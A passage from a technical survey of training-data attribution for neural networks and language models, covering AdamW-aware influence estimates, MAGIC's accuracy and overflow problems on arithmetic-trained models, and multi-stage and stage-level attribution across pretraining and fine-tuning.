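δv ← β₂δv + 2(1 − β₂) · g · Hδθ

Finally, the parameter gap changes by

δθ ← (1 − ηλ)δθ − η · [δm̂/√v̂ − m̂ · δv̂/(2v̂√v̂)]

where the factor 1 − ηλ comes from weight decay and the formula omits Adam's tiny constant ε. In the brackets, the first term is the effect through m and the second is the effect through v. In the example above, the two terms cancel exactly at the first step, so a method that included momentum but ignored v would wrongly predict a gap.

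REPLAY tracks the same three quantities exactly, but only for one query at a time. AdamW-influence uses the outer-product approximation of the Hessian from data value embedding, so one backward pass is enough for any number of queries.

The matrix that summarizes later training is three times as large as in data value embedding, because it also has to cover m and v, and the backward pass takes about three times as much memory and computation. The method also can't compress gradients with random projections, because these mix the parameters, while Adam divides each parameter's update by that parameter's own √v̂. Deng and colleagues instead keep only a random subset of the parameters. For the language models, they repeated this with ten subsets and averaged the scores. Their later software library, *dattri-LLM*, includes the method.

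### Agreement with actual removal

Deng and colleagues ran the tests on a small fully connected network (MLP) and a convolutional network (CNN), both trained on a tenth of MNIST, as well as GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text and Llama 3.2-1B trained on the Alpaca instruction dataset. For each model, they removed 50 or 200 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and compared the ranking of the examples' true effects with the ranking of their scores. They averaged the correlation between the two rankings over 256 or 500 queries.

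| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| MLP, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| CNN, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| CNN, MNIST | 10⁻⁴ | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

These are rank correlations for removing single occurrences, not linear datamodeling scores, so 0.73 for GPT-2 here isn't comparable with MAGIC's 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

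AdamW-influence was better in every row, and the correlation roughly doubled for the language models. The relative improvements can be misleading. The largest, 500 percent, was for the CNN at a learning rate of 10⁻³, where the correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.09 and the scores remained nearly useless.

The improvement seems to come from matching the formula to the optimizer. When Deng and colleagues trained the MLP with plain SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula scored 0.71 and AdamW-influence scored only 0.05. AdamW-influence is therefore not better in general, and a developer who trains with SGD should use the simpler SGD formula.

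The training runs were very short. The dataset and batch sizes imply 78 steps for the MNIST networks, 48 for the GPT-2 results in the table and 64 for Llama. The Llama runs had a planned warmup of 100 steps, so the learning rate apparently never reached the values listed. They also used gradient clipping, which the AdamW-influence derivation doesn't include, so some config-level error may remain.

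Liu and Li tested slightly larger models over even shorter periods. They swapped one batch's gradient for another's in three Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and followed the loss for eight steps. Linear predictions of the largest change in loss had median rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 with the true changes. Neither experiment shows how well the approach would work over the tens of thousands of steps in pretraining.

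### Why errors grow with the learning rate and the remaining steps

For the MLP, Deng and colleagues then measured how much of the SGD formula's error disappeared when they switched to AdamW-influence, and attributed that part to the optimizer mismatch. Nearly all of the remaining error came from misestimating the parameter shift, and very little from using the query's gradient to convert that shift into a change in loss.

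The share of the error due to the optimizer mismatch grew as the learning rate fell, even though at 10⁻⁵ the SGD formula ranked examples almost as well as AdamW-influence. This is probably because the decomposition measures the size of the errors. The SGD formula gets the scale of Adam's updates wrong at any learning rate, which makes the error larger but doesn't change the ranking if all the scores are off by the same factor.

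The remaining error depends on the learning rate and the number of steps after the example's occurrence. At every step, the method approximates a curved response with a straight line. A larger learning rate moves the parameters further, where the line fits less well. Each later step adds its own error, so an early occurrence accumulates more error than a late one.

In GPT-2, longer training reduced the correlation much more at the higher learning rate. When Deng and colleagues doubled the training data from 131,000 to 262,000 tokens, and with it the number of steps, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 10⁻⁵. In the MNIST networks, the rankings within a batch were nearly perfect for the last few steps of training at all three learning rates tested, even at 10⁻³, where the scores for the whole run were poor.

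A lower learning rate doesn't remove every error. For the CNN, the correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.77 at 10⁻⁶. If linearization were the only problem, the correlation should have kept rising. The measured error in the parameter shift also includes errors from the outer-product Hessian and, for the CNN, from ignoring a random part of the parameters. The experiments don't separate these errors from those of the first-order approximation.

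The activation function can also increase the error. Liu and Li varied the size of a change to one batch's gradient and measured how the error in the linear prediction grew. In a network with smooth activations, the error grew with the square of the change, as expected for a linear approximation. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the error also grew with the square of the change one step later. By the twelfth step, it grew almost in proportion to the change, because more units were active in only one of the two runs, with or without the change. Shrinking the change then improves the prediction's relative accuracy much less.

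Exact metagradients would remove the curvature approximation, but Deng and colleagues leave methods that compute them, such as MAGIC, to future work. *MathaMAGICal* found that exact metagradients also match retraining over short windows but fail over long ones, so a better Hessian alone wouldn't make attribution reliable over long runs.

### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived a formula for estimating how large an example's error is likely to be. For parameter i at one step, the error is roughly proportional to

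η · (‖δθ‖²/√v̂ᵢ + (Hδθ)ᵢ²/v̂ᵢ)

The first term reflects how the Hessian changes as the parameters move. The second comes from the squared gradients in v, so it is specific to Adam and similar optimizers. Both terms contain the square of the gap δθ, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate. If everything else stays the same, a learning rate ten times lower reduces the error at each step about a thousandfold, while the effect being estimated shrinks only tenfold.

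The proxy adds up these errors over all the steps after the example's occurrence. It needs no retraining, because it uses quantities that AdamW-influence already computes and one additional Hessian-vector product per step. It leaves out how later steps amplify or shrink earlier errors. Liu and Li derive an exact expression for the error under AdamW that accounts for these changes. In this expression, the steps that amplify an example's effect also amplify the error in predicting it. The proxy may therefore underestimate errors in unstable runs.

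The proxy had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the parameters, in a test on all 4,992 training images for the MLP and the CNN at learning rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. This is good enough to flag unreliable scores. However, the test pooled examples from the whole run. Early examples tend to have both larger errors and larger proxy values, so the correlation could be much lower among examples in the same batch. The proxy estimates only the size of the error in the parameters, not its direction, so it can't correct a score.

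### Selecting data a few steps ahead

If errors accumulate over the run, a score that covers only the next few steps could be more useful for choosing data than one that covers the whole run. Deng and colleagues tested this by scoring each candidate example on how much training on it now would lower the validation loss K steps later. At every step, they drew a batch of candidates, scored them with AdamW-influence, and trained on the highest-scoring ones.

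With K = 0, the score covers only the immediate update, as in the earlier method GREATS. The largest K covers all the remaining steps. That isn't practical during training, so the offline version completes a full run, scores every example and retrains from scratch on the best ones. A larger K captures more of an example's delayed effects but adds approximation error.

The comparison used the two MNIST networks and Llama 3.2-1B on two instruction datasets. The table gives the results for one of the instruction datasets, Tulu 3, with a multilingual question-answering dataset as the test. The numbers are perplexities, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The percentages are the share of examples each method kept.

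| Method | Full fine-tuning, 50% | Full fine-tuning, 80% | LoRA, 50% | LoRA, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD formula, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Online AdamW-influence, here with K = 2, had the lowest perplexity in all four columns. Its advantage was clear when the methods discarded half the data. When they kept 80 percent, it led the next-best method by only 0.006 with full fine-tuning and 0.013 with LoRA, which is about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. On the other datasets, it also beat the online SGD formula and matched or beat the offline version. The comparison didn't include random selection, so it ranks the methods but doesn't measure how much any of them helped.

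The results fit the idea that long horizons accumulate too much error, but they don't prove it, because online selection had two other advantages. It scores examples for the model that is about to train on them, whereas offline selection computes scores in one run and uses them in another, which starts to differ as soon as the data changes. Deng and colleagues also tuned K for each setting on validation data, while the offline version had no comparable parameter to tune. They acknowledge that offline selection can be as good or better with a low learning rate, a short run or late-stage fine-tuning.

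Other researchers disagree about how much the optimizer matters in their discussions of LESS, an earlier method that selects fine-tuning data with a one-step score adapted to Adam. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes Adam-based selection as consistently better than SGD-based selection for models trained with Adam. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) also describes the Adam version as more accurate, but concludes that the SGD version keeps most of the practical benefit. The table gives some support to each view, since switching the online method from SGD to AdamW lowered perplexity by 0.143 in the first column and by 0.013 in the last.

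The best horizon also depended on the learning rate. For the MLP on MNIST, Deng and colleagues tried K = 2, 5, 10 and 25. The lowest test error came with K = 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², K = 10 at 10⁻³ and K = 25 at 10⁻⁴. The error analysis predicts this pattern, because smaller steps allow a longer horizon before the errors become too large. At 10⁻⁴, the best K was also the largest tried, so a longer horizon might have done better.

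Looking ahead is also difficult because the next K batches don't exist yet when the software scores a candidate. Liu and Li tested how well the current state predicts later effects. They scaled the changes to a batch's gradient so that all had the same immediate effect, then averaged each change's later effects over 32 random sequences of future batches. A forecast based only on the current state ranked these averages well for two image classifiers over 12 steps, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.76. In an artificial quadratic problem over 32 steps, the correlation was −0.07. A longer horizon can therefore fail because future training is hard to predict, even when the linear approximation is accurate.

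## Testing attribution while a language model learns arithmetic

Trajectory methods accumulate errors over the training steps that follow an example, but most tests of these methods used short runs or fine-tuning. The preprint *MathaMAGICal* tests MAGIC on language models trained from scratch, over both a full run of 30,518 steps and short windows. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and arithmetic problems they generated themselves, so they knew which kinds of problem each model had seen.

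### Arithmetic with one pattern left out

A typical problem starts with a number and applies two operations, such as multiplying 17 by 2 and then adding 6. The researchers wrote such problems in four formats, which they call families:

| Family | Content |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | The problem in a fixed template, followed by each result: 34, then 40 |
| Verbal procedures | The same steps and results in plain English |
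| Code traces | The same steps as assignments to a variable x, with the results as comments |
| Primitive facts | The same operations on unrelated numbers: 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418 |

Primitive facts never show the result of one operation being used in the next. All four families had the same number of tokens and the same average number of repetitions per problem.

The training data included multiplication followed by addition but never addition followed by multiplication. The test consisted of 200 problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3, written in the template of the worked examples. The main 86M model solved 189 of them and the main 152M model solved all 200, while models trained without arithmetic solved none. The generalization is modest, because the training data did include subtraction followed by multiplication.

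MAGIC scored each 512-token block of training text for its effect on the loss on held-out solutions. To check the scores, the researchers removed random sets of blocks, usually 1 percent of the total, retrained from the same starting point in the same order, and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

### Overflow in the full run

In the 86M model's full run, the gradient that MAGIC carries backward through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. At 0.5 percent per step, a quantity grows by a factor of 10³⁸ in about 17,500 steps. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above about 3.4 × 10³⁸. By the end of the backward pass, 44.7 percent of the block scores were infinite or undefined.

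The growth rate roughly accounts for that percentage. If the gradient starts with a size near 1 and overflows after 17,500 backward steps, the blocks from the first 13,000 training steps, about 43 percent of the run, get no usable score.

A number format with a wider range could store derivatives that large, but they would still be useless for predicting the effect of removing a block.

The researchers also capped the size of the gradient during the backward pass, which leaves the trained model unchanged. Clipping made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each backward step is linear, so shrinking the gradient shrinks the scores of all earlier blocks by the same factor. Clipping therefore keeps the ranking within a batch but gives early blocks too little weight relative to later ones.

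These two scores are imprecise because each comes from only 12 subsets. A 95 percent interval around 0.22 would run from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be moderate, but not close to the 0.96 that MAGIC reached on CIFAR-10.

Making training itself smoother didn't work either. When the researchers raised Adam's smoothing constant, ε_root, to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², the model solved none of the 200 problems. The model learned well with the Muon optimizer, but the researchers leave open whether another optimizer could stabilize the scores for a full run.

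### Accurate scores over short windows

The researchers then limited attribution to short windows. In each window, training resumes from a saved checkpoint for a fixed number of steps, and MAGIC scores only the blocks used in those steps. For the main 152M model, they ran four windows of 100 steps, each with two passes over 25,600 new blocks. They retrained on 48 subsets per window and used eight held-out problems as queries.

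| Starting step | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.995 |
| 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.996 |
| 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.985 to 0.994 |

The agreement is impressive given how small the effects were. Removing 1 percent of the blocks typically changed the loss by 0.08 percent in the earliest window and by about 1.1 percent in the latest.

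However, the windows are new continuations, not stretches of the original run. The original run used batches of 64 blocks, while the windows used batches of 512 and a constant learning rate. The number of problems solved barely changed within any window, so the scores explain a gradual fall in loss rather than the jump in accuracy, which came later.

The 86M model shows where the method stops working:

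| Blocks per batch | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 200 (implied by the amount of data) | 0.08 |

The rows with 256 blocks per batch are the best evidence that length matters. At 0.5 percent per step, the gradient would grow only about sevenfold over 400 steps, so overflow can't explain the failure. The straight-line approximation had probably become inaccurate.

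Comparisons between the other rows, or with the 152M model, are harder to interpret. The 400-step window used a smaller model than the 152M windows and half their batch size. The researchers didn't run the 86M model for 100 steps with batches of 512, which would have helped to separate these factors. Most windows also have only one seed, and the four in the 152M table all branch from a single training run.

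For comparison, the researchers scored each block by the inner product of its gradient and the query's gradient at the window's starting checkpoint. On six windows, this simpler method's results ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, while MAGIC's ranged from 0.57 to 0.99. Retraining didn't support the simpler method's scores, even though its ranking of arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful looks plausible.

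That is a weak baseline because it ignores everything that happens after the window starts. SOURCE would have been a stronger one, but it exceeded the researchers' 24-hour limit. In *Bergson*'s GPT-2 fine-tuning test, influence functions with EK-FAC scored 0.26, SOURCE scored 0.39, and MAGIC scored 0.98.

### Why MAGIC's original tests went better

A simple coding error is an unlikely explanation for the full-run failure, because the researchers used the Bergson software that produced the 0.98. The training runs differed in several other ways:

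| Test | Starting point | Steps | Blocks or images per batch | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Random parameters | 600 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 in *Bergson* | Pretrained model | 288 | 64 | 0.98 |
| 86M model, full run | Random parameters | 30,518 | 64 | 0.17 to 0.22, clipped |
| 86M model, window | Checkpoint early in training | 200 | 64 | 0.08 |

The most obvious difference is length, since the full run had about 50 times as many steps as the CIFAR-10 test. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because MAGIC also failed on the window in the last row, which was shorter than the GPT-2 run and had the same batch size. The learning rate doesn't explain this failure either, because it was 0.0002, a quarter of the peak rate that Ilyas and Engstrom used for GPT-2. The starting point may matter more, since GPT-2 had finished pretraining, whereas the 86M model was still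 changing quickly and had only begun to solve the arithmetic problems. The data and queries also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

The smoothness of training probably contributed as well. The CIFAR-10 test used a smoother recipe and much larger batches than the 86M run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) found that batch size affects smoothness.

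Leaving the first few hundred steps unscored isn't always enough. In the length comparison, the 86M windows started after 2,755 steps, and MAGIC still failed at 400 steps.

### Rankings that apply to only one run

Block scores that were accurate for one run barely predicted the scores in another. The researchers ran four windows on the same blocks, varying the batch size, optimizer or ε_root, and the rank correlations between the windows' block scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Different seeds gave similarly low correlations, and the blocks with the most extreme scores overlapped about as often as they would by chance.

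The rankings from the large-batch and Muon settings had a correlation of only 0.01, but errors in the scores don't seem to be the reason, because the LDS was at least 0.97 in the large-batch setting and 0.84 in the Muon setting. Chen and colleagues, who developed SPELL, showed that when the effects of removing examples are additive, the Pearson correlation between predicted and true effects is the same over random subsets as over individual examples. A high LDS is therefore good evidence that the individual scores are accurate for their own run.

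The more likely reason is that the blocks' effects really differ between runs. Many blocks from the same family contain similar problems, so a block's effect depends largely on the model's state when the block appears and on the blocks that follow. A new seed or optimizer changes both. Even within one window, the rankings for the eight queries correlated with one another at only 0.08 to 0.42.

The differences between families were more stable. The researchers took the most helpful 5 percent of blocks and the most harmful 5 percent, then divided each family's share of these groups by its share of all blocks. Chance would give a ratio of 1. Worked examples and primitive facts had ratios of about 2 to 3 in most windows during learning, while web text had ratios well below 1. Averaging over thousands of blocks evidently removes much of the variation specific to a single run.

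### High sensitivity without a clear benefit

Worked examples and primitive facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. This suggests that individual blocks from these two families had large effects, not that either family helped overall.

Suppose that removing each of four blocks in family A would change the loss by +5, −5, +4 and −3, while removing any of four blocks in family B would raise it by 1. Family A has all the extreme scores, but its effects add up to only +1, compared with +4 for family B. In the experiments, the average score of each family was small and changed sign between windows.

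The researchers measured the overall benefit directly by removing whole families from the data. Each run started from the 152M checkpoint that solved 17 problems and trained for eight epochs on 22,400 of the 25,600 blocks. They ran three seeds for each removed family and three with randomly chosen blocks removed instead.

| Removed blocks | Ratio among most helpful | Ratio among most harmful | Average problems solved, of 200 |
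|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 143.7 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random selection | | | 148 |

The four arithmetic families rank in the same order on both measures. This is weak evidence that sensitivity predicts benefit, because four families have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly at random, and the results for code traces and verbal procedures didn't differ significantly from random removal.

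The result for worked examples is large but ambiguous because they were the only family that used the test's template. Without them, the model might have forgotten the template rather than the arithmetic. Format mattered a great deal in other tests, where models that solved up to 99 percent of problems in a familiar format solved at most 2 percent of the same problems in ordinary English.

Primitive facts give cleaner evidence of a benefit, because they neither use the template nor chain operations. With them removed, the model solved 22 fewer problems than with random removal (p = 0.015). This difference would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for testing five kinds of removal. The 86M model had a smaller drop, which wasn't significant.

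Removing web text seemed to help, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the training data from 50 to 57 percent. The gain could have come from that higher share alone.

Deleting a family is also a much larger change than the small ones that MAGIC's linear predictions describe. A family can be essential even if its average score is near zero, as with near-copies of a passage.

### What pretraining on code changed

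In another experiment, the researchers pretrained one 86M model on web text and another on code, neither of which included synthetic arithmetic. Both models then received the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, while the one pretrained on web text solved 26.

This gap may partly reflect how soon each model learned the skill. The researchers continued training for 600 steps from checkpoints taken before each model began improving rapidly, with random blocks removed. The models then averaged 160.5 and 129.5 problems, a gap of 31 rather than 104. The 104-problem gap came from only one pretrained model of each kind, so its size is uncertain.

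MAGIC's scores for short windows within the arithmetic training were very accurate for both models, with an LDS above 0.99. But the calculation treats the starting checkpoint as fixed, so it doesn't score the code or web text used in pretraining. In both models, removing code traces from the arithmetic training did no more harm than removing data at random. Neither test could have revealed the advantage of pretraining on code, which appeared only when the researchers changed the pretraining data.

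## Separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning data

Most language models, like those in the code experiment, go through at least two stages of training. A developer may want to know which pretraining texts influenced an answer from the fine-tuned model, or which stage caused an unwanted behavior.

### Why the classical formula doesn't reach pretraining

After fine-tuning, the parameters are at best a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, in which pretraining examples have no weight. The classical formula therefore can't describe how those examples affected the model during pretraining.

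Suppose the earlier one-parameter model pretrains on numbers with a mean of 3, then fine-tunes to convergence on numbers with a mean of 5. The parameter ends at 5 wherever fine-tuning starts, so deleting a pretraining number doesn't affect its final value. But a pretraining number of 6 has a gradient of 5 − 6 = −1 at that value, so the formula gives it a nonzero score. That score describes the effect of changing the 6's weight in the fine-tuning data.

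Pretraining matters for real networks because their fine-tuning loss has many minima and training usually stops near where it started. The pretraining data affects the result only through that starting point, which the classical formula doesn't include. The formula also can't be applied if fine-tuning replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that labels text as positive or negative, because the fine-tuned model then has no pretraining loss to differentiate.

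### A chain of two sensitivities

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, split the problem into how a pretraining example changes the pretrained model, and how that change affects the fine-tuned one. In the simpler of their two cases, fine-tuning keeps the encoder, the part of the network that turns inputs into features, exactly as pretraining left it. Let W be the encoder's parameters and Θ the parameters of the new output layers. The calculation has three steps:

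1. Apply the classical formula to the pretraining loss. With m pretraining examples, removing z shifts W by ΔW, the encoder's part of (1/m) · H⁻¹∇L(z).
2. Work out how the output layers adapt. At the end of fine-tuning, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss F with respect to Θ is zero, and it has to be zero again after W moves. This gives ΔΘ ≈ −F_ΘΘ⁻¹ F_ΘW ΔW, where the subscripts mark second derivatives.
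3. Add the two effects on the query: removal effect ≈ ∇_W L(q)ᵀΔW + ∇_Θ L(q)ᵀΔΘ.

Suppose an encoder adds w to its input and an output layer multiplies the result by θ. Pretraining sets w to the mean of 100 numbers, which is 2. Fine-tuning on a single example, with input 1 and target 6, sets θ to 2. For a query with input 3 and target 12, the model predicts 10.

Removing a 12 from the pretraining data lowers w by about 0.1. If θ stayed the same, the query's loss would rise by about 0.4. But fine-tuning would then raise θ to fit its own example, which lowers the query's loss by about 0.67. The estimated effect of the removal is therefore −0.27, and rerunning both stages without the 12 gives −0.269. An estimate that left out the change in θ would have the wrong sign.

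### When fine-tuning changes the encoder too

If fine-tuning updates every parameter, the final model no longer contains the pretrained encoder. Chen and colleagues reconnect the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning minimizes its loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters. For a model that keeps all its parameters from pretraining, this means

θ_ft = the minimum of L_ft(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖²

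Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating shows that a small shift in θ_pt changes θ_ft by α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ times that shift. Along a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, a fraction α/(α + h) of the shift remains after fine-tuning.

This factor has the same role as the matrix exponential in SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues had tested on data that arrive in sequence. The two agree in flat directions but differ greatly in steep ones. The table compares α = 0.01 with a fine-tuning run whose learning rate times number of steps is 100:

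| Curvature h of the fine-tuning loss | Share that survives with the penalty | Share that survives with SOURCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The actual training run has no such penalty, so the user has to choose α by hand, whereas SOURCE computes its factor from the run's length and learning rate. Attributions that use the penalty may therefore credit pretraining data with effects that fine-tuning has erased.

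### Small tests with removed examples

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on small convolutional networks. They pretrained one network to tell birds from frogs in CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images from the other eight classes. They pretrained another on the digits 0 to 3 and fine-tuned it on the other six digits. They then removed individual pretraining examples, repeated pretraining and fine-tuning, and compared the actual change in total test loss with the predicted change.

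With a frozen encoder, the Pearson correlation was 0.62 for CIFAR-10 and 0.47 for the digits. It was 0.40 for CIFAR-10 when the encoder was updated. Replacing the Hessians with identity matrices lowered the correlation for the digits from 0.47 to 0.17, so the curvature terms matter. However, the repeated runs started from the trained weights, which favors the formula, and for the digits they lasted only 100 steps per stage.

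Other experiments measured the average absolute score. It was 0.055 when the fine-tuning task was the same as the pretraining task, and 0.025 when the fine-tuning task was distinguishing automobiles from deer. Tripling the number of fine-tuning examples and steps lowered the average from 0.22 to 0.15. Both results make sense, but neither was checked by retraining without particular examples. The number of steps isn't in the formula, so it can affect the scores only by changing the final parameters.

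The practical gain was tiny. Deleting the 10 percent of pretraining images scored as most harmful raised accuracy on the fine-tuning task from 58.15 to 58.36 percent, while deleting a random 10 percent lowered it to 58.08 percent. Chen and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varied between runs.

They also applied the frozen-encoder version to ELMo, a language model with 93.6 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of political tweets. Scoring took 0.94 seconds per pretraining sentence, so they scored a random 1,000 sentences instead of all 30 million, which would have taken almost a year on the same hardware. For a tweet about Jeb Bush's tax cuts, the highest-scoring sentence was about Gordon Brown and security in five provinces, which is hard to interpret as an explanation.

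### Full fine-tuning of language models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, adapted the updated-encoder version to language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Their score, which is positive for a helpful example, is

∇L(q, θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L_pt(z, θ_pt)

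The pretraining gradient is evaluated at the pretrained model, where it is well defined even if fine-tuning later replaces the output layer. The formula omits the constants α and 1/N, so the scores can rank examples but not estimate the size of their effects.

EK-FAC approximates both inverses. The software collects one set of curvature statistics from the pretrained model on pretraining text, and another from the fine-tuned model on fine-tuning text. Each score is an inner product of two adjusted gradients. In a preliminary test on a small language model with a single training stage, EK-FAC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those from a slow iterative solver. This comparison tests how well EK-FAC approximates the inverse, but not how well the scores predict the effects of retraining. Scoring 500 examples for one query took EK-FAC 3.6 seconds, after 1.2 hours of preparation, while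 the iterative solver took 914 seconds.

The method first searches for documents similar in meaning to the query, so that it doesn't have to compute a gradient for every pretraining document. This makes large collections manageable, but the search can miss influential documents that don't resemble the query. For example, a search based on an arithmetic question would probably never select the code that helped the model learn arithmetic.

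Bao and colleagues checked the assumption that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained model by comparing BLOOM-560m with its fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ-560m, and Pythia-2.8b with dolly-v2-3b. The parameters had moved by at most 8 percent of their original size. With α = 0.0001, the penalty would have added only 0.0184 and 0.0047 to final training losses of 1.61 and 0.82. But the derivation also requires the fine-tuned parameters to minimize the penalized loss. A small change in the parameters doesn't show that they do, because a run that stopped early could end just as close to its starting point.

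For the main test, they asked BLOOMZ-560m factual questions, such as where a person was born, and ranked sentences by their influence on the answer. A good method should rank the sentences that state the fact near the top. The candidates for each question included those sentences, 100 with similar wording, 100 about other facts with the same answer, and 100 chosen at random. They ran three trials of 200 questions each.

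With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the multi-stage scores found the right sentences more often than the single-stage influence function, word overlap and the other baselines. At 10⁻⁴, the multi-stage scores differed only slightly from the single-stage ones and from a plain inner product of gradients. Bao and colleagues plot these results without giving exact values, and describe even the best as far from perfect retrieval.

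This benchmark measures retrieval rather than causation, because a model didn't necessarily learn a fact from a given sentence that states it. In a case study, for example, dolly-v2-3b claimed that fortune cookies come from China, but the Wikipedia article with the highest score traces them to Japan. The article is relevant, but only retraining could show whether it contributed to the mistake.

### Assigning an effect to a whole stage

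*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a whole training stage by comparing the real run with one that skips all of that stage's updates and carries out the rest. The paper measures the query by its log-likelihood, so a positive effect means that the stage helped, as with the removal effect.

A counterfactual run that leaves out a training stage also trains for fewer steps, with less weight decay and less accumulated momentum. The stage could therefore get credit for additional training that any reasonable data would have provided. Replacing the stage's data with random data would separate the effect of the data from the effect of the additional training.

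The estimator covers SGD with momentum and weight decay. It starts with a single step. Skipping step t leaves a gap equal to the whole update, both in the parameters θ and in the momentum buffer v, which accumulates past gradients. Each later step then changes the gap as follows, with momentum constant μ and weight decay λ:

δv ← μδv + (H + λI)δθ

δθ ← δθ − ηδv

The second line uses the new δv. At the end of training, the inner product of δθ and the gradient of the query's log-likelihood gives the effect of that step. A stage's score is the sum of its steps' effects. As with data value embedding, the parameter gaps don't depend on the query, so the software can store and reuse them.

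Adding up the estimated effects of a stage's steps causes the same kind of error as adding up those of an example's separate occurrences. Suppose the one-parameter model starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, trains on 4 and 4 in its first stage, and trains on 6 in its second. Its parameter moves to 2, then 3, and ends at 4.5. Skipping either 4 alone changes the result by 0.5, which the estimator gets right. But skipping both leaves the model at 3, so the first stage's true effect is 1.5, while the two estimates add up to 1.0. The total is too low because the estimator shrinks the gap left by skipping the first step as if the second step still happened, and a run without the first stage skips that step too.

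Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound, but their proof uses a slightly different estimate, which leaves the gap unchanged during skipped steps and gives the correct 1.5 here. The bound grows with the square of the size of the stage's updates, and exponentially with the learning rate and the number of steps after the stage begins. A long early stage such as pretraining is the worst case for all these factors except possibly the learning rate.

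### Tests on three-stage runs

Zhang and colleagues trained several models in three stages, each with different data. They then retrained the models without each stage in turn, running the later stages from the checkpoint before the skipped one. The table shows the correlation between estimated and actual effects across test examples, along with the results for data value embedding, which they adapted to whole stages.

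| Data | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of celebrities | Stage estimator | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| | Data value embedding | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Online comments | Stage estimator | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| | Data value embedding | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | Stage estimator | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| | Data value embedding | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

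The stage estimator did better in eight of the nine comparisons, probably in part because it includes momentum and weight decay. The methods were almost equal on rotated MNIST digits and two simpler MNIST tests, with average correlations of 0.946 and 0.942.

These correlations show that the estimator can identify which test examples a given stage helped most. Like the linear datamodeling score, they don't depend on the overall scale of the estimates, so the estimator could give a stage far too little credit without lowering that stage's correlation. The table therefore leaves largely untested whether the estimator can identify which stage helped most, which is the central question about accountability.

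A further experiment used the scores to choose which stages of training to skip. The task was to recognize blond hair in photographs, and the researchers wanted to find when in training the model had learned to rely on gender. They divided a run into ten stages and scored each stage's effect on predicting gender. As predicted, skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and skipping the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086.

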